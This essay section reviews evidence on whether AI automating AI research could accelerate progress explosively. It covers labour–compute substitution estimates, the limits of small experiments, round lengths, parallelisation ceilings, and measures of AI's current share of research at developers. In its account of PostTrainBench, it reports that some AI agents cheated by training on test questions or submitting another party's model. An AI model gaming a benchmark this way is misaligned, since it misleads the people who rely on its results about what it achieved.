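Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ from what AI companies had bought. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. (They report 27 observations, one per company per year, but those years add up to 25.) They took headcounts from the data provider PitchBook. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where they could, and from job advertisements and salary websites elsewhere. They based the price of compute on chip rental rates, adjusted for how much arithmetic a dollar buys.

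Wages and chip prices can identify $\sigma$ because a company responds to them. Suppose pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If the company then uses four times as much compute per employee, $\sigma$ is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, $\sigma$ is about 0.5. In logarithms this is a straight line,

$$\ln\left(\frac{E}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant}$$

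where $w$ is the wage and $p$ the price of compute, and the slope of the line that best fits the data is the estimate of $\sigma$.

The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two look like strong substitutes. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and companies shifted their spending towards it.

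This baseline assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful whatever the size of the models under study. But a developer that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can support. That number is $xE/T$, where $T$ is the compute used to train the company's models and $x$ adjusts for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the frontier size is informative enough, $x$ is 1,000. This method gives an estimate of −0.10 for $\sigma$. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

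The answer reverses because compute got cheaper while frontier runs got bigger. If the price of compute halves and the frontier run grows tenfold, an experiment at frontier scale costs five times as much. In the baseline, a company that spends a growing share of its budget on compute appears to be switching to the cheaper input. If compute is measured in frontier experiments instead, the same company is spending a growing share on an input that has become more expensive, presumably because it can't do without it.

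The lack of records of research compute is a serious weakness of both estimates. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown of the same year gives a very different ratio. Any constant ratio would give the same slope, but a ratio that changed over time would distort it.

The assumption is a bigger problem for the frontier-experiment estimate, because it makes the number of experiments the same for every company in every year, apart from $x$. Only headcount can then respond to prices. An estimate near zero therefore mostly means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies didn't cut staff when staff became more expensive relative to chips. They may have needed the people, or they may have been growing so fast that they hired whomever they could get.

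Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with fewer years of data, with DeepMind alone, with a different compute price and with a statistical correction for other influences on wages. The baseline estimate ranged from 0.89 to 2.77 and the frontier-experiment estimate from −0.77 to 0.13. They call the results qualitatively similar in every case, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the original 2.58. With equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour would multiply effort by about 7 at 0.89, compared with about 35 at 2.58.

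They don't choose between the two versions. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, which instead fell sharply. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including both of them, call the findings "inconclusive". They suggest that a developer could settle the matter by randomly varying how much labour and compute its teams get. This would be expensive. Varying only the AI labour would be cheaper, and the cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

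### What a small experiment can show

The choice between the two versions depends on whether researchers can learn what works at the frontier from much smaller training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the best evidence that this is hard. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the algorithms responsible.

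Researchers trained small models and swapped out one improvement at a time, such as a newer rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers or a newer way of tracking word order. Most of these improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

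Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extending that trend to the compute of 2023 gives about 350 times. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct, which is several times smaller than 22,000.

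If this is right, a good idea may not only look poor in a small test but also be worth little until the developer has the chips to use it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. A million AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms without making the model any better. (Their counterargument is the one already mentioned, that researchers short of compute might look for different algorithms.)

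The case against small experiments is itself extrapolated from small experiments. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (the internal values a model learns in training), which is tiny by present standards. Their figures for 2023 extend a trend far beyond anything they trained, and they warn that the result is sensitive to the slope they measured for LSTMs. The study also covers no innovations after 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become much more important.

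Chan and colleagues take the opposing view, that extrapolation from very small runs already works and that more research could improve it. Their examples are two scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a large model's error from the errors of smaller ones. OpenAI researchers published the first in 2020, and the second is the "Chinchilla" law of 2022. The history of these laws is mixed evidence. The 2020 law led to advice to use too little training text as models grew, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the test models. The Chinchilla law, which is the better rule behind the factor of 3.7, corrected the error after only two years.

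The transformer results also support the case for small experiments. A single small test would have made the transformer look like a modest improvement, but tests at several model sizes, none of them large, showed that its advantage grew with size. Researchers who look for such trends can therefore find many scale-dependent ideas with little compute. They would still miss any idea that makes small models worse and improves only large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and nobody knows how many such ideas there are.

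All this bears on the factor $x$, which Whitfill and Wu assume stays fixed in their model. If AI researchers got steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones, $x$ would rise, and the same chips would yield more useful experiments each year. Even with $\sigma$ at zero, the loop could then get around the compute shortage. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't allow this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the frontier run in the same proportion.

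In practice, developers keep increasing their compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI has also committed to about $50 billion for compute of all kinds in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its 2025 total. Revenue from finished systems pays for some of this growth. But frontier training runs can't keep growing faster than the world's stock of chips for long. Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would require building computing capacity faster, which would take dramatic economic changes because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

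### Twenty million researchers and their chips

Full automation would suddenly make research labour abundant, which is why $\sigma$ matters so much. Chan and colleagues estimate the number of automated researchers at 20 million. They divide the $10^{13}$ tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate daily by about 500,000, the average number of tokens that models produced on a benchmark of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. The factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

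The estimate assumes that expert-level models would cost the same to run as today's models. They might well cost more, because models that reason at length before answering get part of their ability from the extra tokens. The estimate also assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute would go to research. If experts cost ten times as much per token and research got a tenth of the chips, the estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000, which is still far more than the thousands of researchers a frontier developer employs now.

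These researchers would have very little compute for experiments. If OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research compute, $9 billion, were divided among 20 million of them, each would get $450 a year. At $2 an hour, a typical rental price for an Nvidia H100 chip, that buys about 37 minutes a day on one chip. Divided among a staff of 3,000 people, the same $9 billion would give each person $3 million a year.

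Whether 20 million researchers could do much with 37 minutes a day is again the substitution question. They could spend weeks thinking about each experiment, check the code for errors before running it and combine the results of everything tried so far. Chan and colleagues add that the researchers could make experiments more efficient or move to approaches that need less compute, and that some algorithmic progress doesn't need experiments at all. For example, a mathematician can prove that one sorting method takes fewer steps than another, although nobody can yet prove that one way of training a language model will produce a better model than another.

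A developer with so many AI researchers and so few chips for experiments would move chips from inference to experiments until moving more stopped helping. It would end up with fewer researchers, each with more chips for experiments. At present, compute is shifting toward inference instead, from a low base. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

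### Data

A shortage of training data could also stall the loop. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human demonstrations are also limited, because people may struggle to produce useful examples for a model that is already better than they are.

Better algorithms can reduce the need for data if they let a model learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that found that most algorithmic progress works this way. If so, the loop could partly make up for a shortage of data. But they also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as removing low-quality text and writing better exercises. If he is right, the loop needs new improvements to data, and some of those are hard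 to repeat. Filtering web text, for instance, probably helps only once.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test data themselves, but they cite a comparison of web datasets that suggests filtering had modest effects until recently. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although the makers of a newer one claim a tenfold gain.

Developers have increasingly turned to data generated by models. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times, a program can check which attempts succeeded, and training can then reinforce the successful ones. A model trained on its own essays, with no such check, would learn its mistakes too. A test suite or proof checker rejects most mistakes in code or proofs, and can do so millions of times a day without human review.

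AI research suits this method fairly well. An AI system can change a training program, run it and observe whether the resulting model has a lower error, so the research produces data about how to do research. But each check uses compute, and the ones that use the most are frontier-scale experiments, which are already in short supply. In biology, a check may require growing cells for weeks. A shortage of data might therefore hold back the abilities that most people would want from the research loop without stopping the loop itself.

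Somebody also has to build the exercises and the programs that mark them. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design them, and that this kind of data might be easier to expand than web text.

### Growth spurts and the work that remains

A growth spurt, the temporary acceleration that occurs when AI improves only some parts of model training, can end early. Suppose a model's training cost consists of two necessary processes, each taking half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues write the overall efficiency as

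$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

with $A_1$ and $A_2$ both equal to 2 at the start, so that $A$ is 1. If AI makes the second process 10 times as efficient, $A$ rises to 1.8. At 100 times it is 1.98, and it can never reach 2. These are the same numbers as in the column for $\sigma = 0.5$ above, because the formula is the same: two things that can't replace each other, only one of which is growing.

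As with the attention method, the feedback weakens even faster than the total suggests. After the hundredfold improvement, a further 1 per cent gain in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.01 per cent, down from 0.5 per cent at the start.

Spurts of progress are most likely to begin where testing takes little time and compute, as with kernels, the small programs that carry out single steps of a model's arithmetic on the chip. The gains available from better kernels are limited, and AI could use up most of them while architectures, which may take a series of training runs to judge, still improve at the old pace.

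Cunningham and colleagues report a test by METR in which such gains soon ran out. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but after a few thousand dollars they found almost nothing more. This suggests that running an agent for longer is a poor substitute for using a better one. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and they may not carry over to problems that people have worked on less thoroughly.

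Tasks that only people can do hold back the loop in the same way. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of research work a hundred times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If the steps must happen in sequence, the research goes about 9 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would only raise that to 10. If people's share falls to 1 per cent, AI working at the original hundredfold speed makes the research about 50 times as fast. Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks, so AI could do nearly all the work for years without much acceleration, and then progress could jump when someone automates the rest.

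Hard tasks don't necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion, as long as automation keeps reaching more of them. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study which found that sufficiently fast automation could trigger one despite such bottlenecks, although the study assumed that hardware research was automated as well as software research. They add that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult. One may be research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth the chips needed to test them. Lacking it would be a problem for AI, because the scarcer chips are relative to researchers, the more depends on choosing the right experiment.

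## How long one round of improvement takes

Even a well-chosen experiment takes time to run, and training the model that uses its result usually takes longer. In the equations so far, a gain in efficiency speeds up research at once, but a real developer has to wait until a better model has finished training and started work. The length of one full round of the research loop is its generation time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that the generation time largely determines what kind of growth is possible, however large the gain from each round.

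### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law model, progress that speeds up always heads for a vertical asymptote, a date on which efficiency becomes infinite. Ord shows that this is a result of the particular equation. Suppose more generally that $dA/dt = f(A)$, where $f$ can be any positive function. Climbing a small step $dA$ then takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, and adding up the steps gives the time needed to climb from today's level $A_0$ to infinity:

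$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

There is an asymptote only if this total is finite. If $f(A)$ is $A^2$, the total is $1/A_0$, so there is an asymptote. If $f(A)$ is $A\log A$, the time to reach a level $A$ grows like $\log\log A$, which increases extremely slowly but has no limit, so efficiency never becomes infinite. Growth is still faster than exponential, because the growth rate is $\log A$, which keeps rising. Starting from 10, efficiency would square at regular intervals, going to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

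Such an equation could arise if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of $A$, because they learned a little from each other. Ord finds this plausible but considers it a narrow case in a continuous model. If $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A^{1.001}$, it already has an asymptote, and a little duplicated work could slow growth to exponential or less.

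Efficiency cannot reach infinity in finite time if improvement comes in separate rounds that never get shorter than some minimum length. Only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that each round adds $A^2$ to an efficiency of $A$, starting from 1. In the continuous version of this equation, efficiency reaches infinity in the time of a single round. If the gain arrives only at the end of each round, efficiency is 2 after the first round, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth, about 3.3 million. With three-month rounds, that takes 15 months, which would be extraordinary growth but still finite.

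Efficiency can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet it because they add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. Efficiency must also grow without limit over the rounds, but that is a weak requirement. If the rounds shrink as $1/n^{1.01}$, efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time even when the $n$th round adds only $1/n$ to it. If they shrink as $1/n$, it doesn't, even when every round multiplies efficiency by $2^A$.

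We can't tell from doubling times whether growth has a vertical asymptote. In the $A^2$ example, doubling times fall towards zero, but every round still takes three months and there is no asymptote. In another example from Ord, growth rises from 10 per cent a month to 20 and then 30. This is faster than exponential, but it would not produce an asymptote even if the pattern continued. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question without strong assumptions, because his conditions concern the whole future path of growth.

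### An illustration with a minimum length

Suppose the first round takes three months and each later round takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. (The 76 per cent comes from the earlier example with $\lambda = 1.40$, where it applied to doublings of efficiency, not to rounds.) All the rounds together would take $3/(1-0.76)$, or 12.5 months. Now suppose that no round can take less than two weeks.

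| Rounds completed | Months taken, no minimum | Months taken, two-week minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 21.2 |

Without a minimum round length, the developer would have to run its experiments and then train and test a new model in about 46 minutes by the thirtieth round. With the two-week minimum, rounds stop getting shorter after the seventh. If each round doubles efficiency, efficiency will have risen 128-fold by then and will keep doubling every two weeks. At that steady pace, it would rise about 67 million-fold in a year, if the room for improvement lasted that long, compared with 16-fold if each round took three months.

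Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring the time each round takes arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system redesigning its own scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He concludes that an asymptote is somewhat less likely than the economic models suggest, and that temporary faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote is much more likely. He finds it plausible that AI will shorten the rounds until they reach a minimum, and that growth will then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate before leveling off as improvements run out.

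This conclusion rests on Ord's judgement of practical limits, and he gives no figure for the minimum. He also does not think the minimum makes the process safe, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Where the time goes

A round includes experiments, a final training run, evaluation and whatever is needed to start using the new model for research. Chan and colleagues give a length only for the training run, which can currently take three months or more. They say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow steps limit progress.

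Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in a series of steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one, so more chips can speed up each step but can't run all the steps at once. The same limit applies within each experiment. Separate experiments can run side by side unless one depends on another, as when a team tries an idea at a larger scale only because it worked at a small one. The team can't settle the final design until it has those results, and it can't fully evaluate the model until the model is finished, although testers can start on partly trained versions.

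Post-training can let a developer avoid the final run by improving the same model repeatedly instead of starting from scratch. More efficient training would shorten the run. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say nobody knows how far they can go. Developers could also save time earlier in the round if a few small experiments reliably predicted the result of a large one, because they could then skip some of the sizes in between. The last step may already be short, since Chan and colleagues say developers can put improved systems to work on research almost immediately.

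None of these changes speeds up evaluation. If a final run takes 12 weeks and evaluation takes four, cutting the run to two weeks reduces the total from 16 weeks to six. Evaluation then takes up two thirds of the total, which makes it the obvious next thing to cut.

Tom Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how much training time would slow an accelerating loop. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before software research goes twice as fast. For the whole round to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. This requires one more doubling of efficiency, which the developer uses to train an equally capable model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute. The round therefore takes half as long after six doublings instead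 of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where a single doubling makes research twice as fast, retraining raises the number of doublings needed to two.

Davidson also ran a simple simulation, which showed a much longer delay. It began with fully automated research, a training run of 100 days and software that was already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one typical case, software reached infinity after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. When the first run took 30 days, the time with retraining fell to 10 months. The 20 per cent estimate is lower because it assumes that developers have already shortened their training runs as research sped up, whereas sudden automation would leave them with fast research and slow training. Ord argues that software could reach infinity only if training times fell to zero, so these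 figures are more useful for comparing the two cases than for predicting dates.

The 20 per cent estimate is also based on separate research and training steps, but a developer can continue research while a model trains. This overlap can make new models appear more often without shortening the generation time, so the interval between releases is a poor guide to the generation time. A developer that starts a three-month run every month will finish a model every month, but it designed each one three months earlier, mostly without help from the models that finished in the meantime.

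Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on problems with checkable answers. Generation times would be measured in months, whereas the shape of a capability curve depends on the scale used to measure capability. Chess programs, for instance, have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

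### How many researchers can work at once

A developer could try to shorten the research stage by adding AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overestimate how much this would help. The models include diminishing returns, but in them each doubling of the number of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. This is how a thousandfold rise in labour led to a doubling time of twelve minutes in the earlier example. Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times.

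He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a developer can use at once. Better ways to divide and combine work, such as the teams of AI agents that Anthropic has developed, raise this ceiling. If a developer runs a million AI researchers but can find useful separate work for only 50,000, adding another million would achieve nothing until the developer found a better way to divide the work.

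Part of the ceiling comes from the steps that must happen in order within each experiment, which only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten. The rest comes from the difficulty of coordinating researchers. AI systems that do research have an advantage in coordination because new copies don't need years of training and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time rise in the ceiling. But copies of one model share its biases, so a thousand of them may overlook the same idea. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

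The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself improves, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Even a correct estimate of $r$ above 1 is then not enough to establish that progress will accelerate. An estimate below 1 still implies that a loop with fixed outside inputs won't explode.

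Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling on parallel work rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the limits on parallel work from the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find over time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far they raise the ceiling. The history of past improvements could also help. If two improvements work independently, separate teams could have found them at the same time, but if one builds on the other, they probably had to come in order.

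*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the more extreme position that insight is fundamentally serial and extra agents don't help at all to produce new architectures or training methods. The claim about extra agents comes from a theoretical model, not an experiment, and it seems too strong, since several groups can pursue different ideas and the developer can keep the best. Even if the claim is right, progress could still be fast if each agent thought faster. At 100 times human speed, a year of human thinking would take less than four days. But faster thinking doesn't speed up the computations in a training run. An agent working at that speed could do 25 years' worth of thinking while it waited three months for the result.

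### Whether a gain grows or fades

Epidemiologists predict whether an infection will spread by asking how many new cases each case causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to a small extra gain in AI research ability. His recursive reproduction number determines whether the effect of that gain grows or fades from one round to the next:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{h}$$

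Here $a$ is how strongly a gain in ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, and $\chi$ is the share of that effect that remains after evaluation, training and the other steps on the way to a successor. The last term, $h$, is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. (Burtsev writes it as $\sigma$, but $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution here.) The effect grows if the number is above 1.

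Suppose a 1 per cent gain in ability would raise productivity by 3 per cent, but half of that is lost because people can't review all the code that AI writes. If further progress also becomes 2 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Faster review could raise the share of the gain that survives to 80 per cent without any change to the model. The reproduction number would then be 2.4/2, or 1.2, and each round would be larger than the last.

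If AI does all the research and there are no losses, the reproduction number in the Jones equation is $\lambda/\beta$, which is the same as $r$. Burtsev's threshold is therefore close to the earlier ones, and his main additions are the losses and the delay. The delay doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1, but it limits how fast the extra gain can grow. However much compute or staff the developer adds, the gain can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ in each delay period. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the limit is 2.25-fold a year if the delay is six months and about 130-fold a year if it is one month.

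Fast progress is poor evidence that the reproduction number is above 1, because more compute or staff can produce it even when the number is below 1. A loop whose number has only just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary acceleration. Like $r$, the number can fall back below 1 as ideas get harder to find, although Burtsev notes that a breakthrough could open up new room for improvement.

The results of Burtsev's simulations depend heavily on quantities that nobody has measured. He assumed a delay of half a year and set two arbitrary levels of capability, one for artificial general intelligence and a higher one for superintelligence. Getting from the first to the second took 72 years with no feedback, about 12 years with $a$ at 3, and less than half a year with $a$ at 15. Setting $a$ to 0.5 kept the reproduction number below 1 throughout but still brought the first level forward by 2.7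 years and the second by about 22.

Measuring one developer may not be enough, because improvements spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so an effect that would fade inside either company can grow as it passes between them. To estimate the combined number, researchers would need to know how much AI ability raises later research productivity in each company, how much of that effect reaches the next model, how much reaches competitors, and how quickly progress gets harder. They would also need the length of a round to calculate how fast the effect grows or fades.

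*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a more direct test that compares a system with a successor it helped to produce. The successor passes if it can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources. A series of passes counts as recursive improvement. If researchers count work in whole steps, each reduction saves at least one, so the reductions must eventually end unless the test moves on to larger improvements or larger inputs. The test does not measure elapsed time. Researchers would have to record it separately, because a successor that needs half the work may still have to wait three months for a training run.

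## How much of AI research AI does today

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but this doesn't mean it does most of Anthropic's research or that the research is several times faster than before. Developers publish figures for how much code AI writes, which tasks it can complete and how much research it leads under human supervision. All of these could rise without AI progress speeding up. For instance, agents might write the code for an experiment in an hour, but the experiment might then have to wait a week for chips.

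### Code written

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Its share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Company leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic regards 80 per cent as conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because automatic tools, not people, generated some of the rest.

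The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work if nobody would otherwise have made them.

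Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. The time engineers spend on work other than coding also limits the gain. If an engineer spends 40 per cent of the week writing code and AI takes over nine tenths of that, the same work takes 64 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Engineers also have more code to check. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude read each proposed change first. It estimates that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

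Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. But code that passes its tests isn't always code that people want to keep. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study with the self-explanatory title *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. (SWE-bench is a test of fixing real software bugs, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a codebase.)

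### Tasks completed

The steepest rise is on Anthropic's training-code test, in which Claude rewrites a small training program to run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure does not measure a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have worked for years on the code that trains frontier models, so it probably has much less room for improvement.

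AlphaEvolve (2025), a Google DeepMind agent, uses Gemini models to write programs and keeps the ones that score best on automatic tests. It sped up one kernel used in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which reduced total training time by 1 per cent. The kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 per cent. This was a real instance of the research loop, with a model improving the training of its successors, but the gain was small. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by 1 per cent about every three days.

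Training code is easy to score, but for messier work Anthropic uses another Claude model to judge whether a coding session clearly succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff choose which tasks to give Claude, so the rate can change when they choose differently as well as when the model improves.

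In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not require the system to work unaided. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

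That figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 70 per cent of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35 per cent of them without help. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Outside researchers have tested agents on whole projects, with weaker results. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave agents ten hours on a single H100 chip to post-train small models for particular benchmarks. The agents could search the web, collect data and choose their own methods. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for versions post-trained by the models' own developers, who had far more time and compute. On the narrower goal of getting a model to call software functions correctly, one agent's model scored 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the developer's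 version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that somebody else had post-trained.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a harder test. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and someone who has already answered a question may judge another answer harshly. Still, the agents evidently fell short on something other than writing and running code.

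Chan and colleagues, however, report one success, in which an automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Workshops can have laxer standards than the conference itself.

The results fit a pattern in developers' own tests. Cunningham and colleagues summarise recent reports from Anthropic and OpenAI in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails to fix some research bugs that experienced people can fix in hours or days. Models seem to handle everyday faults better. OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but several saw attendance fall in 2026 and one has stopped holding them.

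### Research led

An agent might complete many tasks while people decide the purpose of each one. To measure how much of the whole process AI runs, Anthropic built an R&D Automation Index on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale goes from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

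Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, a news article on the index, that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly two thirds of it without leading. None of it was at AL5. Chan and colleagues describe the 26 per cent as work completed "autonomously", which could suggest AL5, but they add that people supervised at a high level.

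Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index is a prototype Anthropic compiled from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The scale also has discrete levels. If much of the work was just below AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in the model could have moved a quarter of it over that threshold in a few months. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent would then exaggerate how much Claude had improved.

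Another way to measure AI's part in research is to count the hours that agents work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June agents had worked fewer hours than humans. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI's ratio measures how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of agent work count the same whether they lead to an improvement or a dead end.

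People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of research activity, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. (Planning takes few words whoever does it, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.)

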